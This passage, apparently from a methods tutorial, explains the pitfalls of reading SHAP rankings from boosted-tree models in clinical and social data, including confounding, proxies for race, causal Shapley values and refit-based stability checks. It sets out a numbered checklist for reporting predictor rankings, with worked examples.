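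A laboratory test carries information before anyone sees the result, because a doctor usually orders it out of suspicion. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied records from two Boston hospitals and found that, for most of the tests they could compare, the time at which doctors ordered a test predicted three-year survival better than the result did. XGBoost accepts missing values and learns which branch to send them down, so the SHAP value of a test combines the result with the decision to order it. Take a model that predicts death from one test, with invented numbers:

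| Test | Share of patients | Predicted risk | SHAP value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ordered | 80% | 1% | −1.15 |
| Normal result | 15% | 4% | +1.85 |
| High result | 5% | 15% | +12.85 |

A normal test result has a positive SHAP value, because most patients were not ill enough for anyone to order the test. Ordering fewer tests would not save lives, and if a hospital tested everyone, the model's predictions would be wrong.

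Treatments can also appear in a ranking as ordinary predictors. Chen and Huang (2026) predicted disease-free survival after breast cancer surgery with an XGBoost model trained on 861 patients. Its concordance was 0.75 in 304 patients from a separate database. They list endocrine therapy and chemotherapy among the major contributors by SHAP, along with tumour stage and lymph node involvement.

Endocrine therapy blocks hormones that some tumours need to grow, and doctors prescribe it when the tumour has receptors for them. Such tumours also tend to relapse less in the first years after surgery. The SHAP value of the therapy can therefore reflect the benefit of the drug, the kind of tumour and, since treatment lasts for years, whether the patient stayed well enough to start or continue it. Randomised trials have shown that the drugs reduce relapses, but the SHAP value doesn't estimate by how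 much. Doctors give chemotherapy more often to patients at high risk, so its SHAP value could make a helpful treatment look harmful.

### Spending, postcode and race

The outcome itself can be a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted health spending as a substitute for health need, and race was not among its predictors. But less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. As a result, at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 18 to 47 percent.

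SHAP values for such a model would accurately explain its predictions of spending. They could not reveal the problem that spending differs from need, because the model does not include need.

More often, one of the predictors stands in for a protected attribute such as race. Suppose a bank's past credit scores were 10 points lower for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. The bank trains a model on these scores but leaves race out. Half of the applicants live in an area where 80 percent of applicants are Black, and half in an area where 20 percent are. The model learns to subtract 8 points in the first area and 2 in the second.

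Race has no SHAP importance because it is not in the model, and postcode has a mean absolute SHAP value of 3. Black applicants now lose 6.8 points on average and White applicants 3.2, so more than a third of the original gap remains. Adding income, type of employment or school attended to the model could predict race more accurately and restore more of the gap.

An audit that checks only the rank of the protected attribute would therefore pass this model. Adding race to the predictors would not make the audit reliable, because a model can split on several proxies first and leave little for race to explain. Mean absolute SHAP also understates a large penalty on a small group, as it did for the rare mutation. Auditors should compare predictions and errors between groups, check how well the other predictors predict the protected attribute, and ask whether the outcome measures the same thing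 in every group.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that methods applied to a finished model cannot certify that it treats groups fairly. They reason that fairness depends on what would happen if a person's group were different, which observed data do not determine without causal assumptions. SHAP can still expose a problem, for instance when postcode ranks high without a good reason, but a ranking with no suspicious predictors is not evidence that the model is fair.

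### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Some versions of Shapley values use causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their consequences. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply them to relapse in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Genes can affect the stage of the disease, but the stage doesn't affect the genes a person inherits or, in their model, the activity of genes in the tumour. With genes, stage and one confounder such as age, only three of the six orders remain:

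- genes, stage, age
- genes, age, stage
- age, genes, stage

Each remaining order has a weight of one third. Genes no longer lose credit to the stage, which comes before them in half of the orders used for an ordinary Shapley value.

To see the difference in numbers, take one mediator from the simulation above, so that $M = 0.7X + \text{noise}$ and the model predicts $3M$. If $X$ comes first, conditional SHAP expects a prediction of $3 \times 0.7x = 2.1x$, which is the full effect of $X$. If $X$ comes second, it adds nothing. The mean absolute values are:

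| | $X$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 2.92 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.84 | 2.54 |
| Asymmetric SHAP | 1.68 | 2.39 |

Asymmetric values use conditional SHAP because marginal SHAP ignores the connection between $X$ and $M$, so it would give $X$ zero in any order. They need at least a partial causal order of the predictors, which must come from outside the data. They also treat an association as an effect if something else causes both $X$ and $M$. If having richer parents leads to both more schooling and better occupations, and parental income is not in the data, asymmetric values credit schooling with its whole association with occupation, including the part due to parental income.

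Causal Shapley values address this by changing the value function to

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

where $do$ means that somebody sets the predictors in $S$ to these values, and the other predictors respond only if $S$ affects them. In the example of the stained fingers, setting the staining does not change how much a person smokes, so staining gets no credit when the model uses only smoking. To compute these values, the researcher has to state which predictors affect which. When predictors are correlated but neither comes first, the researcher also has to say whether they affect each other or share an unmeasured cause.

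Even causal Shapley values explain the predictions of $f$, which was fitted to observational data. If an unmeasured confounder affects both a predictor and the outcome, the model has learned the spurious association, and no ordering of the predictors can remove it.

### COVID-19 in US counties

In *Causal connections between socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19 in the USA*, Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022) computed causal Shapley values for boosted trees that predicted each county's rate of confirmed COVID-19 cases. They analysed three regions and two periods, with predictors such as population density, income, unemployment, commuting time and the share of non-white residents.

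They had to assume a causal order, and they tried several. One ran from the non-white share to employment and the share of older residents, then to income and type of work, then to poverty and insurance, and finally to density and transport. Another started with employment. They admit that the choice is quite subjective.

In the eastern states, the non-white share ranked first in the first half of 2020 under all three main orders, while commuting time and density swapped places depending on the order. On the west coast, the share of employed residents was in the top three under only two of the three orders. Banerjee and colleagues also shuffled the groups of predictors in one order 20 times. The importance of the non-white share, density and commuting time changed little, but the importance of the weaker predictors varied a lot.

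They take this as evidence that the result is robust, and it does show that the leading predictors don't depend much on the assumed order. But every shuffled version used the same model and columns, so the test could not detect a confounder missing from the data, such as how many residents had to keep working in person. Their comparison with a linear regression has the same limitation. A health department also can't change the non-white share of a county. A policy would have to target whatever connects that share to infections, such as crowded housing or exposure at work, and the ranking doesn't identify that.

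### When a ranking is not enough

A study needs a separate causal analysis whenever it claims or implies that changing a predictor would change the outcome. Recommending a treatment, proposing a policy, or calling the top predictors "drivers" or "targets for intervention" all imply this. A study that only describes which predictors its model uses doesn't need one.

To estimate an effect, the researcher starts with one predictor, one outcome and a diagram of what affects what. The researcher then adjusts for the confounders of that predictor and leaves out its mediators and colliders. Another predictor usually needs a different set of adjustments. For example, occupation mediates the effect of schooling on income but may confound the effect of union membership. A single model with all the predictors therefore cannot give the effect of each one, whichever method the researcher uses to explain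 it.

Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) developed, uses flexible models such as boosted trees for the adjustment. One model predicts the outcome $Y$ from the confounders and another predicts the treatment $D$ from them, in both cases for people who were not in the training data. The effect is the slope of the outcome's residuals on the treatment's residuals:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i (D_i - \hat D_i)(Y_i - \hat Y_i)}{\sum_i (D_i - \hat D_i)^2}$$

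For example, the models may predict that a patient takes two tablets a day and has a systolic pressure of 150 mmHg. If the patient actually takes three and has a pressure of 146 mmHg, this suggests an effect of −4 mmHg per tablet. The formula combines such evidence from all patients. Small errors in the two models matter little because the bias depends mainly on the product of their errors. The method also gives a confidence interval.

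In Vannucci's simulation, $X_1$ has no confounders, so an ordinary regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone would give the correct total effect of about 6.3. The difficult step was deciding to leave the mediators out, which the researcher has to do before running any software. Double machine learning also requires that the data contain all important confounders and that similar people received different treatments. If doctors give a drug to everyone with a certain diagnosis, the data contain no comparable untreated patients. The researcher then needs a randomised trial or a natural experiment, such as a change in prescribing rules that affected some hospitals before others.

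## Checks to run before ranking predictors in clinical and social data

A ranking can misdescribe the model or the population even when it isn't interpreted causally. The checks below are numbered in running order because an early failure can make the later ones pointless. For example, if a model predicts no better than a simple rule, it hardly matters whether its ranking is stable.

### 1. State the question

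The researcher first writes down the claim that the ranking is meant to support. A claim about the model, such as "This model relies more on age than on blood pressure", requires only the fitted model. A claim about the population, such as "Age is more informative about stroke risk than blood pressure is", also requires refits, new samples and preferably a measure that uses the outcomes, such as SAGE. If the claim implies that changing a predictor would change the outcome, no SHAP ranking can support it, and the researcher needs a causal analysis instead.

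Many papers mistake an explanation of the model for a finding about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, looked at more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42 percent drew conclusions about the data, claiming that a predictor had a positive or negative relationship with the outcome, that one predictor mattered more than another, or that a few predictors mattered most.

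Ragodos and colleagues then simulated data with linear relationships. The explanations often got the direction of a relationship wrong, even when the predictors were independent and the model predicted well. One reason is that a SHAP value measures how much a predictor raises or lowers one person's prediction, not the slope of the relationship. In a linear model, dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the person's value and the average for that predictor recovers the slope. This correction reduced the errors in the simulations but did not eliminate them, so Ragodos and colleagues advise using explanations only to propose hypotheses. Mean absolute SHAP ignores sign, so these results weaken claims about direction more than they weaken rankings.

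### 2. Check accuracy and calibration on held-out cases

The researcher compares the model with a simple baseline on cases left out of training. If the baseline predicts the outcome as accurately, the ranking provides little information about that outcome.

Lee (2026), in *Explainable machine learning framework with Granger-based temporal predictive validation*, predicted monthly spending by South Korea's national health insurance from 60 economic and social indicators. The models learned from the years 2000 to 2019, and the final test covered 2022 and 2023:

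| Method | Typical error for total spending |
|---|---|
| Assume that this month equals last month | 0.093 |
| Lasso (a linear model) | 0.110 |
| LightGBM | 0.242 |

Lee explained the LightGBM model anyway, because the simple rule contains no indicators to explain. But LightGBM was no more accurate than the simple rule in those two years, so there was no gain in accuracy for a ranking to divide among the indicators. When Lee retrained the models every month, LightGBM's error fell to 0.048, slightly below the lasso's 0.050. Retraining probably helped because spending kept rising, and boosted trees cannot follow a trend far beyond the outcomes they were trained on. Lee describes the results as hypotheses for monitoring, not as evidence of causes.

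The SHAP values must also come from the model that passed the test. In *Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Baloi, Sandesc and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 90 dialysis patients would have a dangerous fall in blood calcium after parathyroid surgery, as 41 did. The XGBoost model they evaluated had shallow trees, a low learning rate and strong penalties, because default settings overfitted such a small sample. For the SHAP analysis they fitted another XGBoost model to all 90 patients, with deeper trees and a learning rate more than three times as high, and it is not known how well that model predicts new patients.

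The top predictor in Baloi and colleagues' study is still credible. Alkaline phosphatase, a blood marker of bone turnover, had 6.5 times the SHAP importance of the next predictor. On its own it reached an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.933 for the best model with all 24 predictors, a random forest. The order of the other predictors has much weaker support. The study also used the SHAP ranking to build a bedside risk score, but its AUC was 0.883, so a doctor would have predicted better from alkaline phosphatase alone.

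Calibration matters because SHAP values have the same units as the predictions. If the predictions are too extreme, the SHAP values are usually too large, although their order may still be right. Researchers studying rare outcomes can cause a different problem by removing cases without the event from the training data. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) uses the example of an intensive care study in which 7.9 percent of patients had the infection of interest. Training on equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients would add about 2.5 to every predicted log-odds. This constant cancels out of SHAP values for log-odds, but it moves the predicted probabilities towards the middle of their range, which can reorder a ranking based on probabilities.

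A good test result can also come from leakage. Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the data before filling in missing values, and selecting predictors and balancing the outcome only within the training data. If accuracy falls sharply after an analysis is corrected in this way, the old ranking described a model built partly with information from the test data.

### 3. Map the correlated groups

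Next, the researcher checks which predictors can substitute for one another. Caraker and colleagues group predictors whose correlation exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, and 71 of the 77 datasets in their survey had at least one such pair. Some pairs are obvious to anyone who knows the field. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) cite systolic and mean arterial pressure, and creatinine and the kidney filtration rate estimated from it.

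Pairwise correlations can miss a predictor that several others determine together. If a survey records the shares of a household's budget that go to food, housing, transport and everything else, any three shares determine the fourth, even when no two of them are strongly correlated. The variance inflation factor detects this:

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

Here $R_j^2$ is the share of predictor $j$'s variance that a linear regression on all the other predictors explains. A VIF of 10 means the other predictors explain 90 percent of that variance.

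Of the 1,770 pairs among Lee's 60 indicators, 675 (38 percent) had an absolute correlation of at least 0.70, and 277 had one of at least 0.90. Every indicator had a variance inflation factor (VIF) above 5, and 52 had one above 10. Many economic series rise over two decades, as health spending does, so an indicator may rank high mainly because it follows a time trend. It is hard to explain otherwise why the number of companies listed on the stock exchange ranked first among the indicators for total spending.

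Researchers can still use data with highly correlated predictors, but the correlations change what they can rank. Lee says readers should interpret the SHAP values at the level of broad categories, such as prices or growth. The paper nevertheless lists the top three individual indicators for each type of spending, and readers will probably remember those.

### 4. Fix the SHAP variant, scale and background data

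Before looking at any ranking, the researcher chooses the TreeSHAP variant, the scale (log-odds or probability), the background data, the cases to explain and any survey weights. Each choice can reorder the predictors without changing the model. If the researcher makes these choices afterwards, readers can't tell whether the ranking influenced them.

*Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* (2026), a study of septic shock, describes its SHAP calculation briefly but in enough detail for another researcher with the same data to repeat it. It names the software, gives the random seed, and reports 100 background patients from the training set and 300 explained patients from a separate set. The study used approximate Kernel SHAP for a gradient-boosted model, although TreeSHAP could have computed the values exactly on the log-odds scale.

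Computing the SHAP values again with different background cases shows whether the background sample is large enough. If two predictors swap ranks, the researcher should use more background cases or report a tie. If the path-dependent and interventional variants of SHAP rank two predictors differently, their order depends on how the method divides credit between correlated predictors, and the researcher should report this.

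### 5. Refit the model

To see how much of a ranking's order came from chance, the researcher refits the model with different seeds, with other hyperparameters that give similar predictive accuracy, and on bootstrap samples of the data. The researcher should compute SHAP values on the same cases for every model, so that differences between rankings come from the models.

If a dataset has several visits per patient, the researcher draws patients with replacement, takes all of their visits, and keeps every copy of a patient in the same fold when tuning the model. Otherwise the model may predict well in validation because it was trained on the same patients. The same applies to members of a household, who share an income and an address, and to patients of one hospital. With only five hospitals, resampling hospitals gives a very rough result, and leaving out one hospital at a time is more informative.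 In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two rows per match, one for each team, so they split the matches into training and test sets before creating the rows.

Changing the random seed has no effect if training involves no randomness. Caraker and colleagues give a short program that fits 25 XGBoost models with different seeds and otherwise default settings. They state that XGBoost samples 80 percent of the rows for each tree by default, but it uses all rows and columns. The program therefore fits the same model 25 times, finds no variation, and flags no pair of predictors as unstable. A researcher should confirm that the refitted models differ before treating agreement between their rankings as evidence of stability.

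*Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* (2026), a study of staff turnover, used a neural network on synthetic data and compared predictor rankings over 20 runs. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.94, and all runs agreed on the top seven predictors. Few applied papers report such a check, but this one may overstate how stable the rankings are. The networks seem to have continued training from the same saved point, which would make them agree more than independently trained networks.

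When a model is refit, some parts of its predictor ranking usually change more than others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which used data on credit card defaults in Taiwan, found that the strongest and weakest predictors kept their places across models, while others moved a lot. A paper with results like these could report the leading predictors and leave the rest unordered.

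Zhang and colleagues suggest checking stability with 1,000 bootstrap samples or several random seeds. A model fails their check if influential predictors change rank substantially or if the direction of their effects is inconsistent, but they do not say how large a change is substantial. Failure within a group of correlated predictors usually means that the data cannot separate their effects. If predictors from different groups also swap ranks, the sample is probably too small for a detailed ranking.

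Caraker and colleagues also offer a shortcut that uses a single model, comparing how many trees split on each of two correlated predictors and flagging the pair if the counts are too similar. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27 percent of all unstable pairs. Under their workflow, a single model's ranking still counts as reliable if the shortcut flags nothing, which these figures do not support.

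### A test for two predictors

Suppose a researcher refits a stroke model 25 times. Systolic pressure has an average importance of 0.30, mean arterial pressure 0.28 and age 0.20. In each refit, the researcher subtracts the importance of mean arterial pressure from that of systolic pressure. These 25 differences average 0.02 and have a standard deviation of 0.10. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error:

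$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}} = \frac{0.02}{0.10/\sqrt{25}} = 1$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average difference, $s$ its standard deviation and $M$ the number of refits. A value below about 2 means that the refits do not establish which predictor is more important on average, so the researcher reports a tie. (The two may still differ. The 95 percent interval for the average difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.06.)

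The average difference between systolic pressure and age is 0.10. With the same standard deviation of 0.10, Z is 5, so systolic pressure is clearly more important on average over refits. If the difference between mean arterial pressure and age also has a standard deviation of 0.10, its Z is 4, and age ranks third.

Z does not show how often a single model would get the order wrong. If the differences follow a normal distribution, that share is

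$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|\bar{D}|}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For the two blood pressures it is $\Phi(-0.2)$, or 42 percent. For systolic pressure and age it is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16 percent. Two randomly chosen refits would disagree about 49 percent of the time in the first case and 27 percent in the second, which are the flip rates. So even with a Z of 5, about one model in six would put age above systolic pressure.

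Caraker and colleagues compared this formula with actual refits for 1,325 correlated pairs in six datasets. It worked well when the average difference was at least half the standard deviation. For smaller differences, it predicted that 40 percent of refits would reverse the order, but only 18 percent did. The 42 percent above may therefore be too high. A researcher who already has 25 refits can count the reversals instead of using the formula.

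#### Why Z grows with more refits

If the average difference and its standard deviation stay the same, more refits increase Z without making a single model any more reliable:

| Refits | Standard error | Z for the two blood pressures | Refits that reverse their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 42% |
| 25 | 0.020 | 1 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2 | 42% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 4 | 42% |

With enough refits, almost any difference becomes significant. Caraker and colleagues overlook this when they say that at most about 2.5 percent of refits reverse the order once Z reaches 1.96. By their own formula, a Z of 1.96 from 25 refits means that 35 percent of refits reverse the order. Z would have to be 9.8 for that share to fall to 2.5 percent.

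Their workflow also begins with five refits and the same threshold of 1.96. With so few refits, the estimated standard deviation is unreliable, and two equally important predictors would exceed the threshold about 12 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The appropriate threshold for five refits is about 2.8. Testing many pairs adds more false positives, so the researcher should also correct for the number of tests.

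#### Why Z says nothing about new patients

If only the seed changes, all 25 models are trained on the same patients. More refits then give a more precise estimate of the ranking the method produces on this dataset, including the effect of any chance patterns in the sample. Age might still rank above systolic pressure at a hospital with different patients, however large Z is.

Bootstrap refits do vary the patients, but dividing by $\sqrt{M}$ is still wrong for this purpose, because a thousand bootstrap samples contain no more real patients than ten do. The standard deviation over bootstrap refits is itself the rough standard error for a new sample. If the 0.10 in the example came from bootstrap refits, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference between systolic pressure and age would be

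$$0.10 \pm 1.96 \times 0.10$$

or about −0.10 to 0.30. The pair with a Z of 5 would then be unresolved for new patients. This interval is somewhat too wide for a ranking averaged over seeds, because the 0.10 also includes variation from the seed. The formal intervals in the section on sampling error are more precise about what they cover.

#### How many refits to run

To keep the chance of a reversed order in the averaged ranking at 5 percent, Caraker and colleagues give the formula

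$$M = 2.71\,\frac{s^2}{\bar{D}^2}$$

rounded up. The two blood pressures would need 68 refits, while systolic pressure and age need three. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating both quantities from five trial refits, but in this example the average difference over five refits has a standard error of 0.045, more than twice the difference itself. The formula therefore works poorly for close pairs, which need it most. Twenty-five refits are a reasonable start. If a pair is still unresolved, reporting a tie is usually more useful than running hundreds more.

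### 6. Compare model types

A ranking can be stable over refits and still depend on the choice of boosted trees as the model. The researcher therefore also fits at least one other kind of model, such as a penalised regression or an explainable boosting machine, and compares the models' rankings using the same cases, scale and background data.

If a second model predicts much worse than the boosted trees, a different ranking matters little, because that model may have missed a curved relationship or an interaction. If it predicts equally well, both rankings are consistent with the data, and the paper should report both or only what they share. Lee compared LightGBM's SHAP ranking with the coefficients of an elastic net and found limited agreement. The elastic net had less than half LightGBM's error in the 2022–2023 test, so readers have no good reason to prefer LightGBM's ranking. Lee also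 ran every model with a single seed, so part of the disagreement could come from chance in training.

Baloi and colleagues compared SHAP values for XGBoost with permutation importance for a random forest and found similar rankings. Alkaline phosphatase dominated both, which makes that result more credible. A disagreement would have been harder to interpret, because both the model and the importance measure differed.

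### 7. Repeat in another site or year

Patients, treatments and recording habits differ between hospitals and change over time. Wang and colleagues note a lack of data on whether SHAP rankings from models of lung complications after surgery hold across several centres. Researchers can learn two different things from a second site, depending on what they do there.

Applying the old model to the new site's cases shows only how the mix of cases affects the ranking, because the model is unchanged. For example, if ages vary less at the new site, age will probably have a smaller mean absolute SHAP value. Refitting the model at the new site also shows whether the fitted relationships are the same there.

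*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026) applied SHAP to patients from external hospitals to check whether the model used the predictors in the same way there. The SHAP calculation does not use patients' outcomes, so the model can produce the same ranking as before even if its predictions for the new patients are wrong. Similar SHAP plots are therefore reassuring only if the model also predicts well at the external hospitals.

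The football study shows how hard a changed ranking is to interpret. Tsai and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network on thousands of matches from five top European leagues to predict the goal difference. They then applied the models to 17 matches played by a university team in Taiwan. The SHAP rankings for the leagues agreed closely with each other but much less with those for the university matches. In the neural network, saves rose from eighth to second.

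They also compared SHAP with how much the prediction changed when they moved one predictor at a time towards a level typical of the top leagues. For the random forest, the Spearman correlation between the two measures was 0.93 in the top leagues and 0.42 in the university matches. Refitting with new seeds left the random forest's SHAP ranking almost unchanged in both settings (agreement of 0.99). The neural network's agreement across seeds fell from 0.91 in the top leagues to 0.23 in the university matches.

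Tsai and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different things may determine performance in university football. However, neither model was trained on university matches, and they do not report how well the models predicted them. The result shows that the models' predictor rankings do not hold for university matches, but it does not show which actions win those matches. They also acknowledge that a sample of 17 matches could produce an unusual ranking by chance. They could test this by repeatedly drawing 17 matches from the top leagues and checking how far those rankings differ from the ranking for all top-league matches.

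### 8. Report groups, ties and rank intervals

After these checks, the researcher can report only as much order as they support. In the stroke example, the main result for this set of patients could look like this:

| Place | Predictor | Mean importance over 25 refits | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Systolic pressure | 0.30 | Tied with mean arterial pressure |
| 1–2 | Mean arterial pressure | 0.28 | Tied with systolic pressure |
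| 3 | Age | 0.20 | Above systolic pressure in about 16% of refits |

The ranks describe the average over refits. For a claim about other patients, the intervals should also account for how patients were sampled, which may make them much wider. The table also needs a row that combines the two blood pressure measurements.

Caraker and colleagues recommend making a similar statement, naming the correlated group, giving its flip rate and describing its predictors as interchangeable. They are interchangeable for prediction, but not necessarily for other purposes. For example, income and the debt-to-income ratio may be interchangeable in a credit model, but a rejected applicant can reduce a debt more easily than increase a salary.

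SHAP plots also need care. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists conclusions that a doctor might wrongly draw from a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient's age. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar values. Given a dependence plot, the doctor might also read the patient's value at age 53 from the curve, although the patient's other predictors could make the actual value different. A caption can warn against both mistakes.

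### What reporting standards ask for

SHAP is common in medical prediction studies. The review *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found explainability methods in 56 studies, 29.5 percent of those it covered, and 26 of the 56 used SHAP. A review of sepsis models in intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, found such methods in 64 studies, again most often SHAP. The studies usually ranked predictors across all patients, and few linked the ranking to a treatment decision or a risk threshold. These counts don't measure how many of the rankings would hold if the models were refitted.

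TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. According to Zhang and colleagues, it says researchers should describe their data, how they split them, why they chose the type of model, and how they tuned it. It also covers discrimination, calibration, clinical usefulness, fairness, limitations, and the sharing of data and code. Wang and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI made interpretability a core reporting requirement, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as mainly about complete reporting of methods and propose their stability test as an addition. A study could therefore follow the guideline and still publish a ranking from a single fit.

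The checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in 2026 deals with the explanations themselves. It is a proposal, not an agreed standard. For a ranking from boosted trees, its ten items amount to the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Training data, settings, log-odds or probability, single cases or an average |
| 2. Predictors | Merged columns, groups, and whether the values are absolute or rescaled |
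| 3. Reference | Source and number of background cases |
| 4. Value function | Path-dependent, interventional or conditional |
| 5. Subsets of predictors | TreeSHAP, or how the program samples subsets |
| 6. Axioms | Which ones hold and which do not |
| 7. Approximation | Sample sizes, seeds and remaining error |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the values change when the model or the outcomes are randomised |
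| 9. Quality | At least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability |
| 10. Known problems | Those that apply, such as correlated predictors |

For boosted trees, the simplest version of item 8 is to shuffle the outcomes and retrain the model. The resulting SHAP values show how much importance predictors can get from noise alone.

The checklist would have exposed several problems described above, but it does not require refits. The stability measures in item 9 mostly test whether an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit model explained by TreeSHAP, but their example does not fully comply. It includes a measure of faithfulness but none of stability, and it reports no sampling error even though its 1,000 background cases are a sample of the training distribution. Researchers who want to publish a ranking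 should therefore report the number and type of refits, the flip rates of close pairs and the ranking from another type of model, in addition to the checklist items.

### Choosing a model for its ranking

When many models predict equally well, a researcher can choose one because its ranking fits a theory, a funder's interests or an earlier paper. Readers could not detect this from the accuracy figures. In the stroke example, if 42 percent of refits rank mean arterial pressure above systolic pressure, a researcher who wants that order has a 93 percent chance of finding it at least once in five refits. For age above systolic pressure, the chance is still 58 percent.

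A researcher may do this without intending to mislead, by adjusting the settings while the ranking looks odd and stopping when it looks plausible. Testing explanations for clinical plausibility, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, can expose errors in the data, but it encourages this habit if the researcher responds to an odd ranking by choosing another model. The researcher should instead look for a specific fault, such as leakage or a coding error, and report the original ranking if they find none.

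Preregistration helps because it fixes the decisions before anyone sees a ranking. The plan should state the question, the candidate predictors and their groups, the rule for choosing the model, the SHAP variant and scale, the number of refits and the rule for declaring a tie. It should also say which rankings the paper will report if model types disagree. Lee fixed some choices in advance, including the criteria for selecting indicators and a 12-month window for testing whether an indicator's past values helped predict spending. But Lee then reported the month with the smallest p-value for each indicator. Fixing the window but not the month left twelve chances to find a result for each indicator, and Lee corrected for this only in a supplementary analysis.

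Researchers working with existing data may have seen predictor rankings before writing a preregistration plan. If so, they can set aside data from a hospital or year that nobody has analysed, write the plan, and only then fit and explain the model on those data. Preregistration does not improve a poor model or separate the contributions of two correlated predictors. Researchers can still explore other models and rankings, as long as they label them as exploratory and report how many they tried.
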